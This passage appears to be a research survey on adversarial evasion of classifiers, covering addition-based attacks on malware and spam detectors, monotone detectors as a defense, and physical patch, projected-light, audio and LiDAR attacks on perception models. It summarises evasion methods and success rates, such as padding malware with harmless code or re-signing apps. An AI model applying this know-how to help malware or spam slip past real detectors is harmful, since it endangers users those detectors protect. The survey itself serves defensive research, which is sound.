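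Obfuscation may not explain the whole difference, because DroidBreaker also adds content in much smaller pieces and uses a different search method. The paper doesn't report results for DroidBreaker without obfuscation. McFadden and colleagues found that, with the same attacker knowledge and supply of harmless code, evasion rates ranged from 56.6% to 78.8% depending on the search method. DroidBreaker's small additions might do nearly as well without obfuscation, or obfuscation might be essential against the newer detectors. Running the attack once with only additions would help settle this.

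ADE suggests that rewriting is not always an advantage. It also combined additions with obfuscation, but only 8 of its 50 apps behaved like the originals, fewer than for the repaired transplant or AdvDroidZero. Obfuscation lets the attacker remove suspicious features, but it also creates more ways to break the program. For example, renaming something in one part of an app without updating every reference to it can make the app crash.

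The added size matters less to the attacker than these failures do. The transplant attack made the average app about 1 MB larger, which few phone users would notice. Additions need little storage and few submissions, but much of the attacker's effort is wasted if a third or more of the altered apps have to be discarded.

### Commercial scanners

Scano and colleagues also submitted 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal and let DroidBreaker use up to 10 submissions for each. On average, 27% of the engines flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones.

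Some of that drop comes from re-signing the app rather than from adding or obfuscating content. Anyone who changes an Android app has to sign it again with a digital certificate, and a scanner that recognises known files by their exact contents may then fail to match it. Replacing only the certificate, with the code unchanged, lowered the average from 27% to 22%, which is 5 of the 14 percentage points. Comparing only the first and last figures would therefore overstate the attack's effect.

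Even after the full attack, about nine of the 70 engines still flagged each app on average. Whether that counts as evasion depends on which scanner the victim uses. An attacker who has to get past one particular product has a much better chance than one whose app goes through a store that consults all 70 engines.

### Training a detector on additions

A defender can run the attack first and train the detector on the results. McFadden and colleagues did this for 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new version of REPLICANT with full access to the detector, then added the altered malware that evaded it to the training data. Afterwards, REPLICANT evaded the hardened detectors 9.9% of the time on average. The method of Pierazzi and colleagues, which was not used in this training, evaded them 16.3% of the time.

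The hardened detectors were less accurate on unmodified apps at first. In the first month after training, their average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 74.8%, compared with 80.4% without the extra training. Over three years, their average score was slightly higher than without it, perhaps because the altered samples had prepared the detectors for some of the ways malware changes.

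The protection depended on the attacker having no new code to add. In another test, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the available pieces of harmless code. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it was limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them. It could only add code in both cases, so a threat model that allowed "additions" without listing the pieces would have covered both. A defender trying to keep up by retraining would have to anticipate which harmless apps the attacker will copy from next.

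## Detectors that additions cannot fool, and what they cost

Adversarial training protected the Android detectors only until the attacker obtained harmless code that the training had not covered. A defender can avoid this problem by building a monotone detector, whose maliciousness score never falls when someone adds content or features. A three-line proof shows that such a detector resists addition-only attacks. However, the detector can't use anything an attacker could add as evidence that an input is harmless, so it misses more malicious inputs or blocks more harmless ones.

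### The condition and a proof

If a robust detector flags x, it also flags every x′ with x ≼ x′, meaning every input the attacker can make from x, here by additions alone. This holds however much is added, and even if the result is harmless. Suppose a filter flags a scam email, and an employee forwards the whole email to the security team with the line "Is this genuine?" at the top. The forwarded email is the scam plus a few words, so a robust filter must flag it too. Whenever a harmless input contains everything the detector can observe in a malicious one, a robust detector must either flag the harmless input or miss the malicious one.

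Gimenez and colleagues treat a detector as a feature mapping φ followed by a classifier f, so that s(x) = f(φ(x)). Their Proposition 1 says that the detector is robust if additions to the input can never lower a feature and increases in the features can never lower the classifier's score. The proof is short:

1. Take a flagged input x, so f(φ(x)) ≥ τ, and any x′ with x ≼ x′.
2. Additions never lower a feature, so φ(x) ≤ φ(x′) in every feature.
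3. Higher features never lower the score, so f(φ(x′)) ≥ f(φ(x)) ≥ τ, and the detector flags x′.

The proof does not depend on how much the attacker adds or knows. It therefore holds even against a white-box attacker who can add unlimited content, and it certifies the detector for every input at once.

This argument requires both halves of the proposition. If the averaged spam filter from earlier has no negative weights, its classifier is monotone in each word's share of the message. Adding neutral words still gets spam past it, because its feature mapping is not monotone under additions.

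### The converse

Proposition 2 runs in the other direction. For any robust detector, it says, there are functions g and h such that

f∘φ = (f∘h)∘(g∘φ),

where f∘h is monotone. In other words, g converts the original features into new ones, and the detector's score is a monotone function of the new features.

This is much less helpful to a defender than Proposition 1, because it gives no method for finding a useful g. The detector's own score is a valid g. If g computes the score and h picks any list of features with that score, then f∘h returns the number it receives, so it is trivially monotone. This construction works for every detector, including ones that are easy to evade.

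A robust detector also needs new features that additions cannot lower. The proof by Gimenez and colleagues assumes that additions never lower a robust detector's score, and therefore that robustness guarantees such features. But their definition of robustness requires only that additions never change the verdict from flagged to passed, so the score may still fall. The argument works if g is the verdict itself, with 1 for flagged and 0 for passed, because every robust detector's verdict is monotone.

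For example, a spam filter could add up the positive weights in a message and flag it if they reach 1.0. It could let harmless words lower a flagged message's score, but never below 1.0. If a spammer added five business words to the spam message "pills discount click", its score would drop from 2.8 to 1.0, and the filter would still flag it. An analyst could use the lower score to decide which flagged messages to review first. But the filter would block exactly the same legitimate mail as one that ignored harmless words, so relaxing the requirement on the score doesn't make the verdicts more accurate.

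A score that never falls has a practical advantage because the guarantee holds at every threshold. If an operator raised this filter's threshold to 1.5, the padded message would pass.

### The toy filter without its negative weights

The simplest way to make the original toy filter monotone is to set its five negative weights to zero.

| Message | Score with negative weights | Score without them |
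|---|---|---|
| "pills discount click" | 2.8, flagged | 2.8, flagged |
| The same with five business words added | 0.9, passes | 2.8, flagged |
| "tablets click" | 0.7, passes | 0.7, passes |
| Legitimate note with "pills", "meeting" and "regards" | 0.5, passes | 1.4, flagged |

Adding text to a message no longer fools the filter, but editing the existing text still does. The filter also blocks a legitimate note about someone's pills, because it now ignores the words that used to identify the note as ordinary correspondence.

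Raising the threshold to 1.5 would release the note, but also a spam message that says only "discount click", which scores 1.4. Retraining the filter might find better positive weights, but it couldn't separate this note from a spam message whose only known word is "pills".

### Choosing features that additions cannot lower

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined how easily an attacker could change each feature of a Windows malware detector in each direction. The features recorded whether something was present, such as an imported function or an attempt to open a particular file. The researchers kept features that attackers could easily change in only one direction, or not at all, and dropped those they could easily change in both. This left eight of the original 13 feature categories, one of them only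 in part.

An attacker can easily load a library while the program runs instead of listing it in the file, so the researchers merged the features for these two methods into one. They also dropped features based on short sequences of Windows function calls, because an attacker could probably break up a suspicious sequence, and so remove a feature, just by adding calls that do nothing.

Removing a digital signature from a program is easy, but Incer and colleagues considered it difficult to get malware signed by a trusted organisation. A detector can therefore treat a signature as evidence that a program is harmless and stay robust, as long as attackers cannot add one, but Microsoft has found that some can. Its account of the monotone models in its Defender antivirus describes criminals who impersonated registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and a strain of ransomware, LockerGoga,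 that carried such a signature. The models therefore ignore certificates.

Incer and colleagues trained and tested boosted decision trees on more than a million programs. The monotone version caught 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% from the detection rate of an ordinary classifier that used all the features. This drop, which they call the cost of security, combines the effects of the monotone constraint and of discarding five categories of features, so it doesn't show the effect of the constraint alone.

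Gimenez and colleagues tested the importance of the features more directly. They compared EMBER's thousands of features with 40 features they chose because attackers without the source code would find them hard to reduce. They ran eight automated attacks against 200 detected malware samples for each model, limiting each attack to 60 seconds. "Resisted" means that no attack got the sample past the model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

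| Model | AUC, 40 features | Samples resisted | AUC, EMBER | Samples resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With EMBER's features, the monotone models were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones. These features include histograms, whose values can fall when content is added, and a monotone classifier gives no protection in that case. With the 40 features, the monotone models resisted every attack, as expected from the proof, but so did the ordinary neural network. A defender who chooses the monotone network over the ordinary one gives up 21 points of AUC for protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

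The researchers also tried to learn safe features from 1,033 examples of attacks. They discarded every EMBER feature that any of these attacks had lowered, and trained a random forest on the rest. This model resisted every test attack, with an AUC of 95.2%, one point below a random forest trained on all the features. But a random forest isn't monotone, and a new attack might lower a feature that none of the examples had lowered.

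Their other method, ERDALT, combines fragile features instead of only discarding them, as a defender could merge the counts of two equivalent function calls. It learns a linear layer L with L(δ) ≥ 0 for every feature change δ seen in the examples, and passes the result to a monotone network. Because L is linear, the effects of several changes add up and stay non-negative. This proves robustness if the list of possible changes is finite and known. For a histogram it usually isn't, because adding the same text to two files changes their byte shares by different amounts. In the test, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and resisted attacks on 96% of samples.

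### Non-negative weights

A neural network can be monotone without special features if its inputs and every weight after them are non-negative. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, points out that on present-or-absent features, training such a network amounts to learning a monotone Boolean function, a rule made of "and" and "or" without "not". Such a rule can flag an app that sends text messages and reads the contact list, but it can't make an exception for apps that also contain a well-known messaging library. Kouzemtchenko then relaxed the restrictions to regain accuracy, which also gave up the automatic guarantee of monotonicity.

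Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured the loss in performance from this defense on malware and spam. They set any negative weight to zero after each training step. The harmless examples still influenced the threshold, but features typical of harmless files ended up with no weight. This design requires a single malice score, because if a network compares separate scores for "malicious" and "harmless", an attacker can fool it by raising only the harmless score.

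Their malware detectors were MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and a linear model that looks for six-byte sequences. They trained both on 2 million files. For spam, they used two public collections, from 2006 and 2007, and a linear filter with 10,000 words. The white-box attacker could only add content.

| Detector | Malicious inputs caught, ordinary | Caught, non-negative | Evasion rate, ordinary | Evasion rate, non-negative |
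|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Six-byte sequences | 98.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 | 99.9% | 94.0% | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary models were very easy to evade. Adding 41 byte sequences got every file past the linear malware detector. Adding seven words was enough for every spam message in the 2006 collection, and four words were enough for the 2007 collection.

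Fleshman and colleagues argue that the loss suits security products, because the non-negative malware detectors mainly missed more malware, without raising many more false alarms. That argument doesn't hold for their spam filters. If the test messages had the same mix of spam and legitimate mail as the full collections, the reported precision implies that the non-negative filters blocked about 15% of legitimate mail for 2006 and 7% for 2007, which is too much for any mail service to use them at those settings.

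The 0.6% of files that evaded the non-negative MalConv did so through a feature that additions could lower. MalConv processes up to 2.1 million bytes and fills the space left after a shorter file with a special end-of-file value. Malware in the training data was smaller on average than harmless software, so the network had learned to treat this filler as a weak sign of malware. Adding a section to a small file replaced some of the filler and lowered the score. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. The researchers propose making the filler contribute nothing to the score.

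### Monotone detectors in use

A monotone detector is especially useful for watching a program as it runs, because the log of the program's actions only grows. Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) built one at the security company Kaspersky and described it in *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*. New log entries can raise a program's score but never lower it, so the detector can stop the program as soon as the score crosses the threshold, without waiting to see whether later activity would clear it. In one example, a ransomware program's score crossed the threshold after about 350 events, early enough to save the rest of the user's files.

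On complete logs, the monotone models were less accurate. The ordinary model scored a harmless log above a malicious one in about 2 of every million pairs, compared with between 6,000 and 13,000 for the monotone models. But when each model classified the log after every entry, the ordinary model's AUC fell to 0.51, little better than guessing, because harmless programs often looked malicious at some point. The monotone models' results didn't change. The comparison favours them somewhat, since the ordinary model was trained only on complete logs.

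Microsoft has used monotone models in Defender since late 2018. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both. According to the company, one monotone model blocked malware that nothing else would have blocked on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

Combining detectors can weaken the guarantee. If the antivirus blocks every file that the monotone model flags, adding content to one of those files won't get it through. The ordinary models can catch some files that the monotone model misses, although the combination also produces every model's false positives. But Microsoft feeds the models' outputs into another model that makes the final decision. If that model lets a low ordinary score offset a high monotone score, an attacker may still succeed by adding harmless content to lower the ordinary score.

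### Adding up evidence or taking the maximum

Making every weight non-negative greatly restricts a neural network. MalSets, the Android detector that Herzog and colleagues propose in *More Is Never Less*, restricts only the final layer. The rest of the guarantee comes from how it combines features.

Their starting point is DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin. Its first layer multiplies the app's list of zeros and ones, x, by a matrix of weights, W₁, which amounts to adding up a learned list of numbers for each string:

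W₁x = Σ wₛ, summed over every known string s in the app.

Harmless strings can cancel malicious evidence because some entries in wₛ are negative. In an invented example, each word in a message contributes two numbers, one for evidence of spam and one for evidence of ordinary business. "Pills" contributes (1.4, 0) and "regards" contributes (−0.5, 0.6). The final layer subtracts the business total from the spam total and flags the message if the result is 1.0 or more.

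| How the filter combines the words | Spam evidence | Business evidence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills" alone | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4, flagged |
| "pills regards", adding up | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3, passes |
| "pills regards", taking the maximum | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8, passes |
| The same, with no subtraction in the final layer | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4, flagged |

Taking the maximum keeps the spam evidence at 1.4, no matter how many words the spammer adds. But the spammer can still raise the business evidence, which the final layer subtracts from the score. The guarantee therefore requires a final layer that never lowers the score when one of these numbers rises.

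Herzog and colleagues observed the same two effects in real detectors. Against DeepDrebin, a white-box attack reduced the share of active units that pointed towards malware from 28% to 13%. When they used the maximum and left the final layer unrestricted, the attack couldn't reduce those units, but it still succeeded by raising the share of active units that pointed towards harmless software from 63% to 71%.

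MalSets processes an app in four steps:

1. A general text encoder, which the researchers did not retrain, converts each string in the app into 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network converts each string's numbers into 200 new ones, looking at one string at a time.
3. The detector takes the maximum of each of the 200 numbers over all the strings.
4. A linear layer with non-negative weights turns the 200 maxima into a score.

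If S is the set of strings in the app, o is the set the attacker adds, and r gives the 200 maxima, then

r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S)

in each of the 200 positions. The non-negative final layer preserves this order, so the score cannot fall. The neural network in the second step can have weights of any sign, because the numbers for one string don't depend on which other strings are present. In Jorgensen's spam filter, which scored each part of a message separately, extra words could still lower the score of the part they were in. MalSets avoids this by treating each string as a separate part.

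Summing the network's outputs in the second step gives the same guarantee as taking their maximum. The outputs are never negative, so they can't cancel each other out. A version of MalSets that used a sum was also impossible to evade by additions, and was only slightly less accurate.

### How MalSets performed

The researchers tested MalSets on 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024, and counted an app as malware if at least two VirusTotal engines flagged it. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, used the next six months for tuning, and reported results for the following 30 months. Every month, most detectors received the true labels of the 400 apps they classified with the least confidence.

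The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, chosen from a collection of 33,280, many of which had the same effect on a detector's features. The table compares MalSets with a version of it with an unrestricted final layer. In each attack, the attackers modified all the malware the detector had caught, and apps that then evaded detection counted as misses in the F1 score.

| Attacker | How it chooses code | Average evasion rate, 13 non-monotone detectors | F1, unrestricted version | F1, MalSets |
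|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48.1% | 38.4% |
| Blind random | Any piece | 62.3% | 29.2% | 38.4% |
| Informed random | Any piece that adds a visible feature | 82.8% | 25.7% | 38.4% |
| AdvDroidZero | Search guided by the detector's score | 61.3% | 36.0% | 38.4% |
| EvadeDroid | Random, keeping what lowers the score | 89.5% | 17.6% | 38.4% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Largest drop in score, with full knowledge | 96.4% | 2.3% | 38.4% |

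The white-box attack succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against every existing non-monotone detector except RAMDA, which it evaded 64.4% of the time. RAMDA also flags apps that look unlike its training data, so large additions may sometimes make detection more likely. No attack evaded any monotone detector, including MalSets. The proof implies this result, so the experiment mainly checks that the software meets the proof's assumptions. The researchers computed the attacks on features and did not run modified apps.

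Without an attack, MalSets lost about a fifth of its F1 score to the monotone final layer. Other designs lost more:

| Design | F1, unrestricted | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |

Restricting only DeepDrebin's final layer lowered its F1 score to 17.5%. The white-box attack still evaded it every time, because harmless strings could cancel malicious ones in the earlier layers.

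Herzog and colleagues describe MalSets as state of the art, and it is clearly the best of the monotone detectors they tested. However, two existing detectors had higher F1 scores when nobody was attacking. DRMD scored 43.6%, and TIF, which is designed to cope with changes in malware over time, scored 39.6%. All these scores are low. If a detector with an F1 score of 38.4% had equal precision and recall, it would miss more than 60% of malware, and more than 60% of its alarms would be false.

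The advantage over ordinary detectors also shrinks if those detectors can learn from the attacks. In another test, the attacker modified all the malware from January 2022 onwards, and analysts could label some of the modified apps each month. The white-box attack's success rate against the unrestricted version of MalSets fell to 24.5%, and that version's F1 score was 36.7%, less than two points below MalSets's. A more careful attacker kept adding code to each app until the detector's confidence was high enough that the app would not be sent to an analyst. This lowered the unrestricted version's score to 30.3%, while DRMD reached 34.1% and MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

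The choice therefore depends on how much of the malware its authors have padded. If they have padded all of it, MalSets does better than its unrestricted version, even when the padding is randomly chosen code. MalSets scores nearly ten F1 points lower than the unrestricted version if they have padded almost none, and its protection is then rarely needed.

### Malware that fits inside harmless apps

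The forwarded scam shows why a monotone detector cannot avoid some errors, and Herzog and colleagues estimate how common these errors are with Android malware. Their explanation is brief, but they appear to count the malware whose visible features all occur together in at least one harmless app. A monotone detector must score that app at least as high as the malware.

The share fell from 32% of malware with a vocabulary of 10,000 strings to 14% with 100,000 and 3% when the vocabulary included every string. A larger vocabulary helps because it reveals differences between apps. For example, a spam message and a patient's note may both contain the word "pills", so a filter has to check for something else, such as the seller's web address, to distinguish them.

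A monotone detector can still catch the 32%, 14% or 3% of malware that fits inside a harmless app, but only by flagging those harmless apps too. This overlap doesn't explain most of the performance lost to monotonicity. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 strings raised the F1 score of a monotone model with the text encoder from 35.0% to 38.6%. Using every string, which turns the model into MalSets, left the score at 38.4%, although the share of malware that fits inside a harmless app fell from 14% to 3%. A simpler monotone model with a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 strings and no text encoder reached 40.5%. The remaining loss probably comes from what these models learn, since a detector that could tell all but 3% of malware apart from harmless apps might in principle do much better.

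### Removal, fragile features and poisoned training data

Monotone detectors give no protection against an attacker who can hide or remove malicious features, because removing a string from an app can only lower the detector's score or leave it unchanged. Herzog and colleagues write that monotonicity protects MalSets against the removal of harmless features, but their proof covers only additions. A harmless string could supply one of the 200 maxima, so removing it could lower the score.

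They also say that removing malicious features from a real app without breaking it is an open problem, although DroidBreaker hid such features in apps that mostly kept working. Nobody has yet reported how DroidBreaker does against MalSets, which would be a more informative test than another addition-only attack. Both Microsoft and Fleshman et al. make the more modest claim that monotone models force attackers to use changes that are harder to make.

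The guarantee also fails if the feature extractor drops some of the original features when the input grows. MalConv's filler and sequences of function calls have this problem, and so would any detector that read only the first part of a file. For the guarantee to hold for MalSets, the extractor must still output every string from the original app after the attacker adds code, and the detector must process all of them.

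Finally, the proof concerns a detector that has already been trained, and Incer and colleagues and Herzog and colleagues both leave poisoning out of their threat models. An attacker could publish a harmless app that contains every string found in a piece of malware. If an analyst correctly labels this app as harmless and adds it to the training data, a monotone detector has to learn either to block the app or to let the malware through.

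## What adding means in images, sound, sensor data and graphs

A monotone detector resists additions only if the original features remain after the attacker adds something. Words in a message usually remain, but every position in a photograph already holds a pixel, so anything the attacker adds replaces something else. Fleshman and colleagues met this problem when they extended their malware work to images. They concluded that an image attacker has no features to "add" or "remove", and instead let the attacker change any pixel as long as the total change stayed within a limit.

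Image researchers use the word "additive" in a different sense. Jordan and colleagues describe additive threat models as those that allow only bounded noise on the existing pixels. The noise can be negative, so an additive attack can darken a pixel as well as brighten it. Either change replaces an existing pixel value, which makes it an edit, however small the difference.

In many image studies, the attacker tries to hide a harmless object, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign, from a detector meant to find it. The attack succeeds when the object's score falls below the detection threshold. The object corresponds to the malicious input in spam and malware detection.

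### Four ways to add something to a picture

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied printed decals on the roofs of vehicles seen from the air. Their simulation computes each pixel of the altered picture as a mixture. In simplified form,

x′ = (1 − α)x + αp,

where x is the original pixel, p is the decal's pixel and α is the decal's opacity at that point. Where α is 1, the original pixel is gone. A value between 0 and 1 gives a translucent overlay. At α = 0.3, for example, 70% of the original value remains in the mixture, and the new pixel can be brighter or darker than the old one.

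A border, such as a pirate might put around a streamed boxing match, enlarges the picture without changing any of the original pixels. But many detectors shrink a picture to a fixed size before they analyse it. In *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks with projected light, the object detector YOLOv3 received pictures of 416 × 416 pixels. If a border doubled the width and height of such a picture, the original would occupy only 208 × 208 pixels after shrinking, a quarter of what it had. A stop sign 40 pixels wide would shrink to 20, which is smaller than any sign in the study's training pictures. The smallest signs there were 25 pixels, a size chosen because the detectors could still find them confidently.

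| Change | In the world | In the pixels the detector reads |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch or sticker | Addition | Edit, because it replaces what it covers |
| Translucent overlay | Addition if it is a film on the object, neither if software applies it | Edit |
| Border | Neither, because the scene is unchanged | Addition at full size, edit if the detector shrinks the picture |
| Projected light | Addition | Brightening only, if the camera's settings stay fixed |

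The argument for additions holds fairly well for the border. The payload survives as long as viewers accept a smaller picture, and a border takes almost no effort to add. The border can also lower the score without containing anything that looks harmless, much as neutral words lowered the score of the averaged spam filter. A defender can undo the attack by cropping out the border before classification.

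Some images have something like empty space. In MNIST's images of digits, the background is black and the digit is bright, so an attacker can add brightness without covering any of the digit. Fleshman and colleagues show an attack that made an ordinary network classify a 1 as a 0 by brightening a ring of background pixels. Against their non-negative network, the attack had to darken the 1 itself. Adding brightness without covering anything depends on the black background, which a street scene doesn't have.

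### Printed patches

Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017. According to Shrestha and colleagues, that work showed that one bounded region of a picture can dominate a classifier's output whatever else the scene contains. A year later, Eykholt and colleagues put printed patterns on road signs and tested them from different distances and angles. Their attack, RP2, had a reported success rate of 63.5%.

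Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced RP2 under the same conditions and got 60.5%. They then tried RP2 and other published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial vehicle models. They trained their stickers on publicly available models, because the commercial ones are secret, and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, training model and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One attack worked every time on one vehicle function, but success on one car was a poor guide to success on another.

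Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. Once a commercial system has detected a sign, it tends to keep it in memory until the car has passed. An attacker who wants to hide the sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect it. With 20 such moments and an independent 90% chance of success at each, the sign would stay hidden with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment would give a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real camera frames aren't independent, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on that. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50–90% by the older measures to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

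This memory works like a detector that keeps the highest score among the parts of a message, so later frames can't cancel an earlier detection. But the memory doesn't protect against a patch that works in every frame.

### Does the patch work by what it adds or by what it covers?

A patch may hide an object from a detector simply because it covers part of the object, so a fair test compares it with a plain patch of the same size in the same place.

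Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, made this comparison with YOLOv10, which they used to detect people. Each patch was half as wide as the shorter side of the box around a person, and about half the people in the test pictures carried one. Other patches appeared at random places in the scene. Without patches, the detector's average precision, which reflects both missed people and false detections, was 0.59. Plain grey patches lowered it by 0.07, to 0.52. In the experiment's simplest setting, patches with an optimised pattern lowered it by a further 0.10 on average, across the original detector and several versions trained to resist patches, and by at most 0.16. The pattern therefore had a larger effect than the covering, but the covering also mattered.

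Shrestha and colleagues found much less effect from the pattern. They subtracted the success rate of a control decal of the same size from that of each optimised decal, and the difference never exceeded 2.6 percentage points on the four object detectors they tested. Most of the apparent success came from placing any object on the roof. Consistent with this, a method for tracing which parts of a picture support a model's decision showed that the decal, although added to the image, worked largely by suppressing the evidence of a vehicle underneath it and didn't draw the model's attention to itself.

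The decals did better in simulation against some segmentation models, which label every pixel of a scene. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect with printed decals, but their test was too small to rule out the simulated success rate of 12.1%. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports results more favourable to the attacker, with strong suppression of two conventional detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantial suppression of the transformer-based YOLOS. It also reports that printed patches worked in a pilot test.

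A patch can affect detection without covering its target. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Lian and colleagues suppressed detections in aerial images with patches in the background. This is closer to padding a spam message, because it changes the target's surroundings but leaves the target's own pixels intact.

An attacker can also combine patches with edits to the image. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested object detectors with patches designed to fool image classifiers. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 36.88 to 33.62 with patches alone and to 20.89 with patches plus noise of a kind that occurs naturally. The comparison has no result for noise alone, so the noise may account for most of the second drop by itself.

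For a patch on a car or a person, the payload survives without any effort from the attacker, because the car or person is still there underneath. If people still have to read a traffic sign, the attacker must also keep it legible. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) puts its patches along a sign's edges because earlier attacks tended to interfere with the numbers and arrows that drivers look at. Printing is cheap, but the printer's colours, the size of a roof panel and the distance to the camera limit what the attacker can make. The weakest premise is that harmless content lowers the score, since the score may drop because the patch hides the pixels under it.

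### Projected light

A projector adds light to an object and removes nothing from it. In *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021), the picture that the camera records is

g = V·M(f) + b,

where f is the pattern sent to the projector, M converts it into brightness, V describes how the surface reflects each colour, and b is the contribution of the background light. With fixed camera settings, turning the projector on can raise pixel values but can't push them below b.

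Raising pixel values can remove information. Suppose a sign has letters with a brightness of 200 on a background of 80. If the attacker adds 100 to the background alone, the difference in brightness falls from 120 to 20, and the letters become hard to make out. A detector that relies on such contrasts isn't monotone in brightness, because its score can fall even when no pixel gets darker.

The attacker can also make darkening possible by lighting the object first. Gnanasambandam and colleagues lit the object evenly, which most classifiers tolerate, and then varied the light above and below that level, so some pixels became darker than they were under even light. A camera's automatic exposure could also darken parts of the picture. When Lovisotto and colleagues raised the room light from 120 to 600 lux, their camera shortened its exposure from 33 to 9 milliseconds. If a projected pattern triggers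 the same adjustment, the parts of the scene outside the pattern will look darker in the picture.

Lovisotto and colleagues aimed an office projector at a real stop sign from two metres away. They first projected 27 colours to learn how the sign's surface changed them, then computed a pattern that should hide the sign at many distances and angles. The table describes four ambient light levels. Success means the network missed the sign in a video frame.

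| Ambient light | What happened or would happen |
|---|---|
| 120 lux | Over 99% success against three of four networks; Mask R-CNN resisted better at close range |
| 300 lux | Much less success against Mask R-CNN and one other network |
| 600 lux | Clearly weaker against all four |
| About 18,000 lux, a sunny day | The sign would hardly show the projection |

In another test, a car drove towards the stop sign shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux. Two networks missed the sign throughout, and the other two missed it more than 77% of the time. Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its eight-sided outline alone, and projecting a pattern onto the sign's face doesn't change that outline.

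The attack's success depends on the object's surface as well as the daylight. Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried 64 times to get real objects classified as a specific wrong class, 16 times for each of four objects, and succeeded 31 times. The attack worked all 16 times on a cardigan, 8 times on a ball, 4 times on a mug and 3 times on a teddy bear. A bright red shirt or a shiny apple is difficult to attack because added light barely changes the colours that the camera records. The overall success rate of 48% isn't comparable with the 99% for the stop sign, because causing one specific error is harder than hiding a sign.

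Some attacks put material on an object first and activate it later with light. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) applied fluorescent ink to signs and triggered it with ultraviolet light. They report 98.31% success in low light.

Projected light leaves the payload untouched and disappears when the attacker switches it off. The equipment is affordable, but the attacker also needs a line of sight and a dim scene. A sticker can turn a red sign black or white, whereas most projections onto a red sign only produce other shades of red. Projecting light can therefore produce fewer images than applying stickers, even though stickers cover what is beneath them.

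### Sound played over other sound

Sound allows additions that a picture doesn't, because two sounds can occur at the same time. If x is the original sound wave and a is the added one, a microphone that isn't overloaded records x + a. Small positive and negative changes to a recording therefore correspond to adding a real second sound, whereas in a picture they would be edits.

The second sound can nevertheless remove something. Detectors often measure how much energy a sound has at each frequency. If the two sounds have strengths X and A at some frequency and their waves are out of step by an angle θ, the combined energy is

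X² + A² + 2XA cos θ.

If two sound waves of the same frequency each have an energy of 1, their sum has an energy of 4 when they are in step and 0 when they are exactly opposed. For unrelated sounds, these effects average out to about zero, so adding a sound usually raises the total energy. An attacker who can match the original closely enough could still cancel a tone the detector looks for by adding an opposed wave. This is easier in a file than in a room, where the relative timing of the two sounds changes as the listener moves.

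Gilmer and colleagues describe two earlier attacks on speech recognition. In one, devices obeyed commands that people couldn't understand. In the other, small changes to a clean recording fooled a speech-to-text system, although the altered recording was 99% similar to the original. The second attack supports the premise that added sound can change a model's output, and shows that listeners may still hear nearly all of the original.

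In audio, whether the payload survives depends on how loud the added sound is. Playing music over a pirated commentary leaves every word in the recording, but if the music is loud enough, nobody can hear the words. Anyone who has the file can easily add sound to it. Additions can also work by dilution. If a detector first scales every recording to the same total loudness, adding a sound lowers the original's share, even when the added sound contains nothing the detector considers harmless.

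### Laser points and network packets

A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and returns a set of points in space. An attacker can send false laser pulses to create points (spoofing) or try to suppress real ones (jamming). Wang and colleagues list both among the attacks that earlier researchers studied.

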